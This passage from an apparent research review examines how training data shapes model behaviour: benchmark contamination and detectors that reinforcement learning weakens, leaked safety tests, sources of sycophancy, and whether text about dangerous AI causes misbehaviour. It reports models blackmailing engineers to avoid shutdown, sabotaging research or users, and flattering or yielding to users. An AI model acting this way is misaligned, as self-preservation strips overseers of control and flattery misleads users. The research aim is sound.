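| AIME 2025 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 10.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.2 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The AIME 2025 problems are a useful check on false alarms because they were written after both models' training data ends. Given 80% of the text, Qwen completed 5 of the 30 problems and Llama 3, presumably because the endings were easy to guess. Neither model completed any when given 60%. The test is therefore more convincing when the model sees less of the question.

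A low completion rate is harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues chose MinervaMath as one of their two contaminated benchmarks because uninformative rewards changed Qwen's score on it so much, yet Qwen completed almost none of the benchmark's problems. Either the completion test missed the contamination or the jump in score had another cause. Searching the corpus for MinervaMath problems could help decide which.

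### Questions written after the cutoff

Another common method compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. A drop after the cutoff suggests that the model had seen some of the older questions. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result depends heavily on how the questions are written.

They collected mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period and had a language model turn their theorems into 1,643 multi-step questions. Eight models with different cutoffs scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from after their cutoff. They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of some of the same papers. On these, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. On fill-in questions from an earlier set of papers, three other models dropped by 3.5 to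 5.3 points. Having a language model rewrite the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, also removed a drop that earlier researchers had reported.

A flat score may therefore mean either that the source papers were absent from the training data or that training on them didn't help. Memorizing an abstract helps a model fill in a word missing from it, but is much less useful for a calculation with several steps. A flat result is somewhat reassuring about whether exposure raised the score, but it is poor evidence about what the corpus contains.

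Zhang, Dev and colleagues checked this explanation on OLMo 2, using papers they knew were in its training data. They used influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how much each training document contributed to an output. For fill-in questions, the source paper was often among the documents with the highest estimated influence. The method was much worse at finding the source of questions written by a language model. A developer who used it to look for contamination could easily miss papers that rewritten questions were based on. The check also requires the training documents, so outsiders can't run it on a closed model.

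### Statistical detectors

Statistical contamination detectors work much like the membership inference attacks that did badly on pretraining data. Reasoning models add another difficulty because they may have trained on worked solutions that the person running the detector doesn't have.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated models and tested ten detectors on them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean training data plus half the questions from six benchmarks, with solutions written by a stronger model. This raised its average score by 8.8 points more than the clean data alone. Several simple detectors then distinguished the trained-on questions from the others with an AUC of about 0.73, and LiRA reached 0.89.

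A short run of GRPO on clean problems weakened all the detectors, and more GRPO weakened them further. The contaminated model kept much of its advantage, scoring about 5 points higher than a model put through the same two stages without the test questions. A developer could therefore hide contamination unintentionally by following supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

The detectors did even worse on models that were already good at reasoning and were then fine-tuned on test questions with full solutions. The models' test scores rose sharply, but almost all the detectors did about as well as guessing. Fine-tuning had made the models more confident both on questions they had trained on and on questions they had not, so there was little difference between the two to detect.

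### Safety tests in the training data

Safety tests can also leak into training data. Researchers who find a model behaving badly often publish the scenario and parts of the model's responses, and other people write about it online. A later model may train on all of this. It might then recognize the scenario as a test and behave well for that reason, or it might learn the bad behaviour from the published examples. Leaked maths answers usually raise a score if they change it at all, but it is hard to predict even whether a leaked safety test will make a model look better or worse.

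In 2025, Anthropic published a set of fictional scenarios in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the company's later attempts to find and fix the cause. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They say both models are "guaranteed not to be aware of this evaluation scenario" because Anthropic pretrained them before it published the scenarios.

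Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, a month before the scenarios did, so outsiders can confirm this argument from the dates without searching the corpus. Haiku 4.5 came out that October, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic about when its pretraining ended.

However, the argument covers only pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic trained the released versions of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on artificial scenarios similar to the test. The dates also don't rule out that the pretraining data included older stories about AI systems that blackmail people, which are relevant to Anthropic's explanation of why Claude did so. The argument also doesn't apply to models pretrained after the scenarios appeared, whose training data could include descriptions of them.

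Kutasov and colleagues also trained Sonnet 4 on similar scenarios. About 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well reduced its rate of misbehaviour on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%. Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations unlike those scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

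This was deliberate training, and web text about a test may have a much smaller effect. But it shows that a model can do well on a published safety test without being equally safe elsewhere. Outsiders who can't search the corpus should also test a model on unpublished scenarios. Changing the names and setting of a published scenario would not be enough, since Sonnet 4.5 was trained on variations of the test and would probably pass the altered version too.

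## Where sycophancy enters during training

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like others to agree with them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the assistant to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose flattering responses, the assistant learns to flatter.

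Two early papers supplied most of the evidence that preference training causes sycophancy. Perez and colleagues showed in 2023 that chat models echo the views users state. Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that sycophancy was widespread in commercial assistants, and that both people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic responses. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) points out that many later papers repeated this explanation without checking whether the models were already sycophantic before preference training.

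The explanation that sycophancy comes from preference training combines two claims. The first is that human preference data rewards agreement, which would be false if people chose the more agreeable response no more often than the less agreeable one. The second is that preference training makes models sycophantic, which would be false if they were just as sycophantic before it. The first claim could be true and the second false if, for example, earlier training had already made the model about as agreeable as it would get.

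### Three models, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues tested the second claim on SmolLM3, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, using checkpoints from each stage of training. They ran three tests:

- **SycEval** asks maths and medical questions, and a language model then argues against each correct answer. The arguments range from a plain contradiction to an invented journal article. The score is the share of challenges after which the model gives a wrong answer.
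- **The opinion test**, from Perez and colleagues, has users describe themselves and their beliefs and then ask the model to choose between two positions. A score of 50% is neutral.
- **ELEPHANT** asks for personal advice. It measures how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a premise it should question.

The table gives the scores in percent. Higher is more sycophantic.

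| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
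| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the model's score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Three of those four increases were in Olmo 3, whose score rose on every test.

After SFT, all three models gave up correct answers on SycEval less often than their base models did, but they flattered users more. Olmo 3's base model validated the user's feelings in 26% of its responses to open-ended advice questions, compared with 84% for the SFT version and 19% for people answering the same questions.

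The largest increase after SFT came from reinforcement learning, which raised Olmo 3's opinion score by 11.7 points. This is surprising because rewarding a model for correct maths and working code has no obvious connection to agreeing with people about politics. But a language model also scored some of Olmo 3's responses, and it may have given higher scores to responses that agreed with the user, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

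### Base models that answer incoherently

The scores for base models are much less reliable than the others. A base model may ramble or start writing the user's next question. On ELEPHANT, Yang and colleagues scored base models only on their coherent responses, which made up between 15% and 48% of responses, depending on the model and the set of questions. Counting only coherent responses raises the figure for Olmo 3's base model from 26% to 47%.

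The problem is clearer in another part of ELEPHANT, which uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The model must give a one-word verdict. On posts where the forum had blamed the author, Olmo 3's base model sided with the author 99.7% of the time and SmolLM3's did so 0.2% of the time. Neither number measures sycophancy, because each model gave almost the same verdict whatever the post was about.

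SycEval doesn't include a neutral follow-up message, so a base model that changes its answer may be yielding to the user or just inconsistent. We therefore can't be sure how much SFT changed the models. The comparison between SFT and preference training is more reliable because both checkpoints can hold a conversation.

### Preference training without human preferences

Yang and colleagues' results refute the claim that preference training creates sycophancy in these three models. They are much weaker evidence about human preferences, because much of the preference data did not come from people. Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs and one of SmolLM3's two preference datasets came from two Qwen models. Training on real users' votes might give a different result.

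Human preferences could also have entered earlier, through the SFT data. Frontier models wrote a sizable portion of that data, and their developers had already trained them on preferences. If human feedback had taught those models to flatter, Olmo 3 could have learned to do the same by imitating them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because the frontier companies don't publish their training recipes.

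*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studied human preferences directly in three public datasets: Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote between two models; Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose the more helpful response; and Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries. A language model graded how agreeable each response was. It also graded whether the user's claim deserved agreement, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy.

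| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People preferred agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. The datasets differed most where agreement was a mistake. When users made unsound claims about morality or relationships, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So whether human preference data rewards sycophancy depends on who is choosing and what the developer asks them to judge.

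Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That seems fair as a description of the data, but they didn't train any models on it. Training may amplify a small preference, and a model rewarded for agreeing with correct claims may learn to agree with incorrect ones too.

Their second experiment shows that amplification is possible when a language model is the judge. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write a grading guide for each. The guide for social harmony rewarded responses that avoided correcting users who were factually wrong. They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using either a guide that emphasized a value or one that emphasized its opposite.

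After 10 steps, the two groups differed by 0.34 percentage points in how often they agreed inappropriately. After 1,000 steps they differed by 2.95 points, with rates of 39.9% and 36.9%, and the difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. The effect is modest, given that the researchers picked values they expected to produce it. Guides for 20 randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

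Sycophancy in a finished product may not come only from training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. An outsider who finds a chatbot sycophantic should therefore check what the product has stored about its users before attributing this to the training data.

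### Scoring training data with a sycophancy direction

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which training data was responsible. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a trait, and activations further along that direction are associated with more of the trait.

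To find a direction for sycophancy, they took 450 questions from the opinion test. Each has two possible answers, A and B, one of which agrees with the user. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer, and recorded the activations at the answer letter, the only place where the two versions differ. The direction, v, is the average difference:

v = average of (activations with the agreeing answer − activations with the other answer)

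The agreeing answer was A in exactly half of the questions, so that v would not just represent a preference for one letter. The next test was whether adding v to a model's activations changed its behaviour on 20 new prompts, including a request to praise a wedding toast that compares marriage to a dishwasher. On a 100-point scale, a judge's sycophancy rating rose from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 for Olmo 3.

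Finally, they ran samples of each model's training data through the finished model and measured how far the activations lay along v:

score = (average activations for the example − average for all the training data) · v / |v|

An example with a positive score lies further in the sycophantic direction than the average example does.

| Model | Mean score, SFT data | Mean score, preference data | SFT examples seen per preference pair |
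|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | +0.025 | +0.025 | 43 |
| Olmo 3 | +0.052 | +0.066 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 | +0.014 | +0.001 | 7 |

SFT and preference data scored about the same for sycophancy in SmolLM3, while preference data scored higher for Olmo 3 and SFT data scored higher for Tülu 3. But the models were trained on far more SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that SFT exposes models to more sycophancy. They call this evidence suggestive and not causal, since a high score means only that an example resembles sycophancy inside the model, not that training on it makes the model more sycophantic.

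There are other reasons for caution. The highest-scoring dataset for Olmo 3 consists of school maths problems about named people, such as a farmer called Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows. Solving these problems doesn't seem sycophantic. Yang and colleagues found that high-scoring data tends to contain named people and cheerful words, so v may partly represent a friendly tone. They also found that pushing a model strongly along v made it answer "Agree" even when the user wanted it to disagree.

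Comparing the amounts of data is also less informative than it looks, because preference training depends on the difference between the two responses in a pair. The preferred responses scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models, so preference training did push toward sycophancy. A few hundred thousand pairs with a consistent difference could have more effect than millions of examples that are only slightly agreeable on average.

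### Yielding before post-training

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked one kind of sycophancy, yielding to pressure, across 741 checkpoints (504 from pretraining) of 30 models and their predecessors. Their method addresses both problems with base models described above.

Each trial starts with a short moral story. In one, the narrator puts peanuts instead of chocolate chips in cookies for a friend, because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, and run every story once with each verdict. The user then gives an opposing opinion, questions the verdict without offering another, or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. The model then gives a second verdict, which the researchers measure by the probabilities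 it assigns to "wrong" and "acceptable". The test can therefore be run on base models that can't hold a conversation, since they also assign probabilities to the next word.

The measure of yielding is a difference:

yielding = probability of switching after an opposing opinion − probability of switching after the neutral remark

At the end of the first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B switched away from its planted verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark, which served as a control. Without that control, the researchers would have mistaken a lot of random switching for sycophancy.

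At that point, yielding was 0.24. Midtraining then introduced instructions with responses, and yielding rose to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion of the stage's 100 billion tokens. Switching after an opposing opinion rose from about 70% to 91%, while switching after the neutral remark fell from 46% to about 32%. That drop in switching without pressure accounts for roughly two fifths of the increase in yielding.

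A related measure suggests that Olmo 3 learned to follow users' opinions before midtraining. When the user gave an opinion in the same message as the story, so that the model had no earlier verdict to abandon, it followed the opinion about as much before midtraining as after. The midtraining data may instead have taught the model how a conversation works, including that a reply to an objection often concedes the point.

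Other models developed differently. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first available pretraining checkpoint, with no sustained trend over the next 52 checkpoints. Apertus 8B yielded little throughout pretraining, then its yielding rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at SFT. Its pretraining data also included instruction-style text, so the low yielding before SFT is some evidence against the idea that instruction data causes yielding. The amount or format of that text may matter, or the cause may be something else that changed when Olmo 3's midtraining began.

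In most of the 30 lineages, yielding was present before post-training, which then raised or lowered it by a median of 0.11. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy, but it places the start earlier than they do, at least for yielding.

A drawback of the planted verdict is that the model might never have reached it on its own, so it is sometimes right to give it up. Huang and Cai cite an anonymous study, still under review, that tested whether models abandon their own correct answers when a user merely questions them. Base models rarely did, but post-trained models did. "Sycophancy" covers several behaviours, and they may not all start at the same stage.

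### Which questions a model yields on

Huang and Cai's second finding gives post-training a larger role. They measured how much each model yields on each of 240 stories, then tried to predict this from earlier checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they made a prediction from how it behaved without pressure. They then added how much the checkpoint yielded on each story and measured what fraction of the remaining error this removed. A fraction of 0 means the earlier pattern of yielding didn't improve the prediction, and 1 means it made the prediction perfect.

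For six Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, the base model's pattern of yielding to an opposing opinion removed at most 15% of the error in predicting the final model's pattern. The checkpoint from after preference training removed 85% to 98%, as we would expect, since only reinforcement learning comes after it. A different assistant trained from the same base model removed at most 44%. The weak predictions from the base model and the other assistants are more informative, because they show that models with the same pretraining end up yielding on different questions.

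In the peanut story, for example, an opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's probability of switching from 12% to 94%, but raised that of Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct only from 49% to 60%. Both models come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model.

This is compatible with the first finding because the average rate of yielding can stay the same while the questions that trigger it change. Suppose a base model yields on questions 1 and 2 out of four, and the finished assistant yields on questions 3 and 4. Both yield half the time, even though post-training has changed the model's behavior on all four questions.

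The pattern formed partly in SFT and partly in preference training. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, across all the kinds of pressure tested, the SFT checkpoint removed 53% of the error and the preference checkpoint removed 92%. Preference training may therefore add little sycophancy overall and still determine whether a model gives in about cookies or about medicine. Someone auditing a model should test that model or a late checkpoint of it, because results from a related model are a poor guide. For Tülu 3 70B, 90% of the stories on which the preference checkpoint was most sensitive to pressure were also among those on which the final model was most sensitive. The overlap was 50% for another assistant with the same base model, and would be 20% by chance.

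### Persona directions in early pretraining

A model may be able to represent sycophancy long before it behaves sycophantically as an assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in the activations of 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Since base models don't follow instructions, the researchers described a character called Alex who had the trait, or its opposite, and let the model continue the text. They then calculated each trait's direction as the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

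The directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They may have formed earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherent text. Adding these early directions to the finished Olmo 3 Instruct still made it express the traits more strongly, although their cosine similarity to the directions at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3 (1 means identical, and unrelated directions would be close to 0). Results were broadly similar for Apertus 8B, whose earliest public checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

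Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training draws out traits that pretraining has already formed. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that pretraining makes assistants sycophantic. To predict the next word of a novel, a model has to represent both flatterers and people who speak their minds. Which of these the assistant resembles could still depend on later training.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also report that preference training did the most to suppress the traits, which seems to conflict with the small increases that Yang and colleagues found in Olmo 3. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how much more sycophantic a model becomes when they push it along a direction, while Yang and colleagues measured how it responds to ordinary prompts. Preference training could make a model harder to push while also making its usual behaviour slightly more agreeable.

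### What the corpus contributed

Most of these results did not require a training corpus.

| Result | What the researchers needed |
|---|---|
| Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons | Checkpoints from each stage |
| SFT and preference data activate the direction about equally | Weights and the data for both stages |
| Olmo 3 yields much more soon after midtraining begins | Checkpoints |
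| Instruction data enters at that point | A description of the midtraining data |
| People slightly prefer agreeable responses | Public preference datasets, but no model |
| A user profile increases inappropriate agreement | Outputs |
| A sycophancy direction forms early in pretraining | Early checkpoints |

Checkpoints were enough to show when sycophancy appeared, but Yang and colleagues needed the training data to look for the documents responsible, and they found only correlations. Huang and Cai say they can locate the changes but cannot isolate a cause, because the data, the training objective and other factors often change together.

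### An ablation that would settle the cause

Researchers could test the rise in Olmo 3's midtraining by starting from the last checkpoint of the first pretraining stage and training several versions for 2,000 steps each:

- one on the original midtraining data, to reproduce the rise
- one on ordinary pretraining data, with the midtraining learning-rate schedule
- one on the original data without the instructions and responses, replaced by the same amount of web text
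- one on the original data with the instructions kept but the thinking traces replaced
- one on the original data plus conversations in which the assistant politely keeps to a correct answer when the user objects

If instruction data causes the rise, yielding should stay near 0.24 in the third version and reach about 0.59 in the fourth. If yielding rises in the second version, the schedule is at least partly responsible. The fifth version would help show whether the model learns to yield from the conversational format or from how assistants in the data respond to objections. Each version should have several runs with different random seeds, and the researchers would have to check that models trained without instruction data still understand the questions.

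Each run would take around 125 H100-hours by the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token, and would cost about $250 at $2 an hour.

Post-training needs a separate experiment, because flattery rose most at SFT. Researchers could prepare two versions of Olmo 3's SFT data, the original and one with sycophantic responses rewritten, and three sets of preference pairs:

- the original pairs
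- the original pairs without those in which the preferred response agrees with a mistaken user
- pairs chosen by people, such as the votes in Chatbot Arena

Training a model on each of the six combinations would separate the effects of the two stages. If rewriting the SFT responses removes most of the flattery regardless of which preference pairs are used afterward, SFT is the main cause. If flattery returns only when the pairs use human choices, the received view about human feedback is right, and Yang and colleagues' models did not show the effect because they learned from other kinds of pairs. Comparing the models' answers to each question might also reveal which pairs make a model give in on which topics, much as researchers have traced lost refusals to particular preference pairs.

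Some of the studies that Huang and Cai cite already compare training runs with different data or objectives, so parts of the experiment may not need repeating. Models wrote many of the original SFT responses, and even the full experiment could not show where those models learned to flatter.

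## Whether writing about dangerous AI makes models misbehave

Language models train on a lot of text about AI, including novels about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. Self-fulfilling misalignment is misbehaviour caused by training on text that depicts AI systems as misaligned. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued for taking it seriously in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). Turner wants developers to change their training data but does not ask people to stop writing about the risks.

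The proposed mechanism starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict what many kinds of character would say and do. When the developer later tells it that it is an AI assistant, it responds as it has learned to predict an AI would. If the AIs in its training data tend to lie and resist being shut down, the model may do the same.

This hypothesis combines two claims: that writing about dangerous AI can make a model misbehave, and that it did so in a particular model. People often present evidence for the first claim as proof of the second. Turner is more careful, calling self-fulfilling misalignment still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

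### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

The best-known use of the hypothesis is to explain why Claude resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs of one scenario. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

- Anthropic's training for helpful and harmless behaviour had accidentally rewarded it.
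- It had spread from some other part of training, such as the training for capabilities.
- The safety training had a gap, and in situations it did not cover, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the third is largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, whereas in the blackmail scenario the model works on its own and uses tools.

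Some of Kutasov and colleagues' evidence comes from a related scenario in which the model has a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often under its own name. They infer that safety training had attached good behaviour to the Claude character. They think that when the model isn't playing that character, it treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go.

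They also tried changing how the model expects AIs to behave. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Misbehaviour fell, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. With a larger dataset of such stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

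Finally, Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller model. The improvements lasted, and even the version without the extra documents got better. They count this as evidence against the first two explanations, since training that encouraged blackmail should have made the model worse. However, these runs used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness. They didn't test whether training on code or other capabilities contributed, so the second explanation remains open.

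None of this evidence is about where Claude's expectations of AIs came from. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned these expectations" from science fiction, but they don't test this claim.

### A remedy that works does not identify the cause

The drop from 65% to 19% shows that new text can change how Claude behaves in the test. It doesn't show that older text, such as science fiction, caused the blackmail, because other remedies worked too, and a remedy can work without reversing the cause. The most efficient was training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, which reduced Sonnet 4's misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to about 1%. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the harmlessness tasks in reinforcement learning also helped.

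All of these results are consistent with a gap in safety training that several kinds of data could fill. To test the claim about science fiction, Anthropic would have to pretrain the same model on data without stories about dangerous AI, repeat the later training and run the scenario again. Kutasov and colleagues do not describe such an experiment.

Models from other companies behaved similarly in the scenario. The Next Web reports blackmail rates of 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80% for both GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta. This suggests a shared cause, which could be the stories about evil AI in the web text that all these models presumably trained on. It could also be their broadly similar post-training, or the prompt they all received, which was designed to make blackmail tempting.

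The characters who taught Claude to blackmail, if any did, need not have been AIs. Cornered people blackmail each other in plenty of thrillers. *Story Imprinting*, an experiment from September 2026, suggests that models can pick up such behaviour from human characters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving and seeking help. In 100 of them, the helper ends up sabotaging the other person. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that the resulting model sabotaged users 16% of the time when they supplied the trigger. A corpus without any AI villains might therefore still teach a model to blackmail. (Fine-tuning on nothing but stories is much more concentrated than pretraining, where they make up a small part of the text.)

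Press coverage left out most of these qualifications. The Next Web's opening lines say the company has "traced" the behaviour to science fiction, while the Anthropic statement it quotes begins "We believe". The article also describes the remedy as stories about AI characters who choose differently in the same kinds of situation, which wrongly makes the remedy look like the direct opposite of the cause. Later, the article does call the science fiction explanation plausible but possibly incomplete.

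### Pretraining with and without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the kind of experiment that is missing for Claude, on much smaller models. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Each model cost about $35,000. The four main versions differed in what they read about AI:

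- The unfiltered version trained on ordinary data.
- For the filtered version, a blocklist removed most text about AI.
- A third version trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems choose a harmful action.
- A fourth trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which they choose a good one.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from blogs, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on blogs and podcasts, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind, showing AIs in similar situations. They generated none for the 1,503 questions based on the textbook, so these can show whether an effect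 extends to new scenarios.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. Post-training was the same for every version and closely followed Olmo 3's SFT and preference training. For the last two columns, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Version | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matched | After post-training, held-out |
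|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned text throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned text in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Misaligned text after midtraining | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Aligned text throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Adding text about misaligned AI throughout training had a small effect. The base model chose the misaligned option 51% of the time, up from 45%, but on the held-out questions the rate was 40% with or without the added text. The model seems to have learned what AIs do in those scenarios rather than a general tendency to misbehave. Contrary to the hypothesis, this version did better than the unfiltered one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train a model out of that behaviour.

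Misaligned text had a much larger effect when the models trained on it late. Base models that trained on about 500 million tokens of it during midtraining chose the misaligned option 60% of the time on held-out questions, and those that trained on it just after midtraining did so 68% of the time. Both also stayed worse than the unfiltered model after post-training. This is the best evidence in the study that such text can do harm.

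Oddly, though, about ten times as much of the same kind of text did less harm when it was spread over all of training. That model became noticeably more aligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of misaligned documents hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. They trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

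The aligned documents had the largest effect, but they covered the same situations as the test. The held-out questions were only moderately different, since the same model wrote them in the same format and on similar topics. The researchers also rewrote public-domain novels to include a kindly AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn, but these had far less effect than the documents written for the test scenarios. They suspect that novels contain too little about how the AI behaves. If so, essays and articles about AI risk may influence models more than science fiction does, although the study never tested stories about evil AI on their own.

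Ai2's OLMo 2 7B was given no special documents about aligned AI. After its own post-training, it chose the misaligned option only 7.7% of the time on the matched questions with the same prompt, slightly better than the version with aligned text. So a model can do well on this test for reasons that have little to do with the text about AI in its corpus.

None of the four main versions, including the one trained on aligned text, resisted emergent misalignment. After the researchers fine-tuned them on a small amount of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all four gave broadly harmful answers. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the version trained on aligned text recommended "absolute censorship".

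### What else the blocklist removed

The blocklist removed far more than stories about dangerous AI, so the filtered model's drop from 45% to 31% may not be due only to the loss of those stories. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. It removed any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "transformer", or that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". Filtering on "transformer" presumably removed some articles about electrical equipment. Another removed document is a news report about a public meeting on military AI ethics.

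Tice and colleagues deliberately made the list broad so that little text about AI would get through. They replaced the removed text by repeating documents that had passed the filter. The filtered model's training data therefore differed from the unfiltered model's in three ways: it had almost no negative text about AI, almost no positive or neutral text about AI, and more repeated text about other subjects.

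The filtered model gave misaligned answers less often than the unfiltered model. Random guessing by a model that didn't know what an AI was can't fully explain this, because random answers would be misaligned 50% of the time.

Position bias is a more serious possibility. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose an option because of its position in the list. Half the prompts put the misaligned option first, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50%. Suppose the unfiltered model chose by position in a fraction b of cases and otherwise behaved just like the filtered model:

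0.5b + 0.309(1 − b) = 0.447

Solving this gives b ≈ 0.72, which means position bias would have to determine nearly three quarters of the answers to explain the whole gap. Tice and colleagues report that their base models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time for most prompts, so position bias probably explains only a small part of the gap.

It is harder to separate the effect of negative text about AI from the effect of other text about AI. A model trained on little text about AI may treat "AI assistant" as another helpful person, in which case neutral text about AI might matter as much as stories about dangerous AI. Four more training runs would help, each omitting one of the following: fiction about dangerous AI, research on AI risk, neutral text about AI, or a random 9.3% of documents. They would cost $140,000 at $35,000 each, and several times that if repeated.

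### Choosing an answer and acting on it

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that two-option questions are a simple measure. Their models were too small for realistic tests with tools and long tasks. In a base model, the questions measure which action the model predicts an AI will take.

The questions were checked in two ways. In the first, GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when answering as a harmless assistant and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. This shows that the right answers are obvious, but not that a model would act on them. The second check is more persuasive. Models with emergent misalignment, which give harmful advice in open conversation, also made many more misaligned choices on the test.

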